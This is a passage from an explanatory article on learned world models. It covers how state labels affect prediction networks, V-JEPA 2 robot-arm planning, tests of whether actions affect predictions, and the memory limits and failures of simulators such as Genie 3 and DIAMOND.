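where $r_t$ is the network's activations at step $t$, $f_{k,t}$ the true value of fact $k$, and $W_k$ the weights of its probe. With $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary self-supervised learning.

The extra task improved prediction, and the prediction loss kept falling as $\lambda$ rose to 64. A network trained with the labels predicted about as well as one twice its size trained without them. Training with the labels also made unlabeled facts easier to read from the network. In a network trained without labels, these facts were no easier to read than in an untrained one, so predicting the next observation had not been enough to produce a clear record of them.

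Zahorodnii also had the networks continue from their own predictions, without further input from the game. Errors grew more slowly in the networks trained with labels while the bird was flying between pairs of pipes, but not while it was passing through a pair. Part of the labels' overall benefit may come from more stable training. Among the larger networks, 62.5 percent of those trained with labels reached the end of training without their weights diverging, compared with 10 percent of those trained without labels.

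State labels don't always help. The chess networks that also learned to output the whole board still made illegal moves when an opponent played to provoke such moves, but an orbit network drifted much less when it also learned to output angular momentum. Labels probably help most when the prediction task gives the network a weak or indirect signal about the state, as distance readings do for a bird's speed.

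### Steerable worlds and robots

LeCun left Meta in 2025 to start a company that builds world models. According to ABC News' *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* (2026), he defines a world model as something that lets an agent predict the consequences of its own actions. V-JEPA does not meet that definition, but one of its successors does.

In 2025, Mahmoud Assran and colleagues at Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze its encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm, with the arm's movements as an extra input. The system plans from a photograph of the goal. It runs many sequences of movements through the predictor, picks the one whose predicted activations are closest to the encoder's activations for the photograph, makes the first movement and plans again. In laboratories that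 didn't appear in its training data, it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65 to 80 percent of attempts, using familiar kinds of arm movement. Its performance depended on the camera's position, and the researchers tried several before they found one that worked well.

In an independent test, Hristov and colleagues checked whether actions affect the predictions of three such networks, LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and JEPA-WM, on small simulated tasks. They kept the real outcome fixed and gave each network the correct action, no action or the reverse of the correct one. Reversing the action raised the prediction error in all three, which shows that the action affects the prediction. Changing the colours also raised the error, although the state of the simulation was the same, so a robot that chooses its movements by comparing activations could be misled by lighting. A network can also pass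 this test and still be wrong about actions that are rare in its training data.

Simulators that people can walk around in must also keep track of what is out of view. Google DeepMind, the developer of Genie 3, said when it announced the system in August 2025 that the generated worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes and that the system retains what it displayed for up to about a minute. It also listed weaknesses, including a limited range of actions and of interactions between characters.

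In 2024, Eloi Alonso and colleagues, who developed DIAMOND, reported that a version trained on recordings of people playing the shooting game Counter-Strike failed on unusual actions. Players who walked up to a wall, so that it filled the screen, might turn round to find a different part of the map. They could also jump repeatedly in mid-air, because people in the recordings had rarely pressed the jump key again before landing. The network had learned that the key sends the player upwards, but not that the player has to be on the ground first. Newer simulators have longer memories and far more training data, so they may not fail in the same way. *World Models* leaves open whether more recorded video can correct such errors or whether a network has to act for itself. A few recordings of people pressing the jump key in mid-air might be enough to correct the jumping error.
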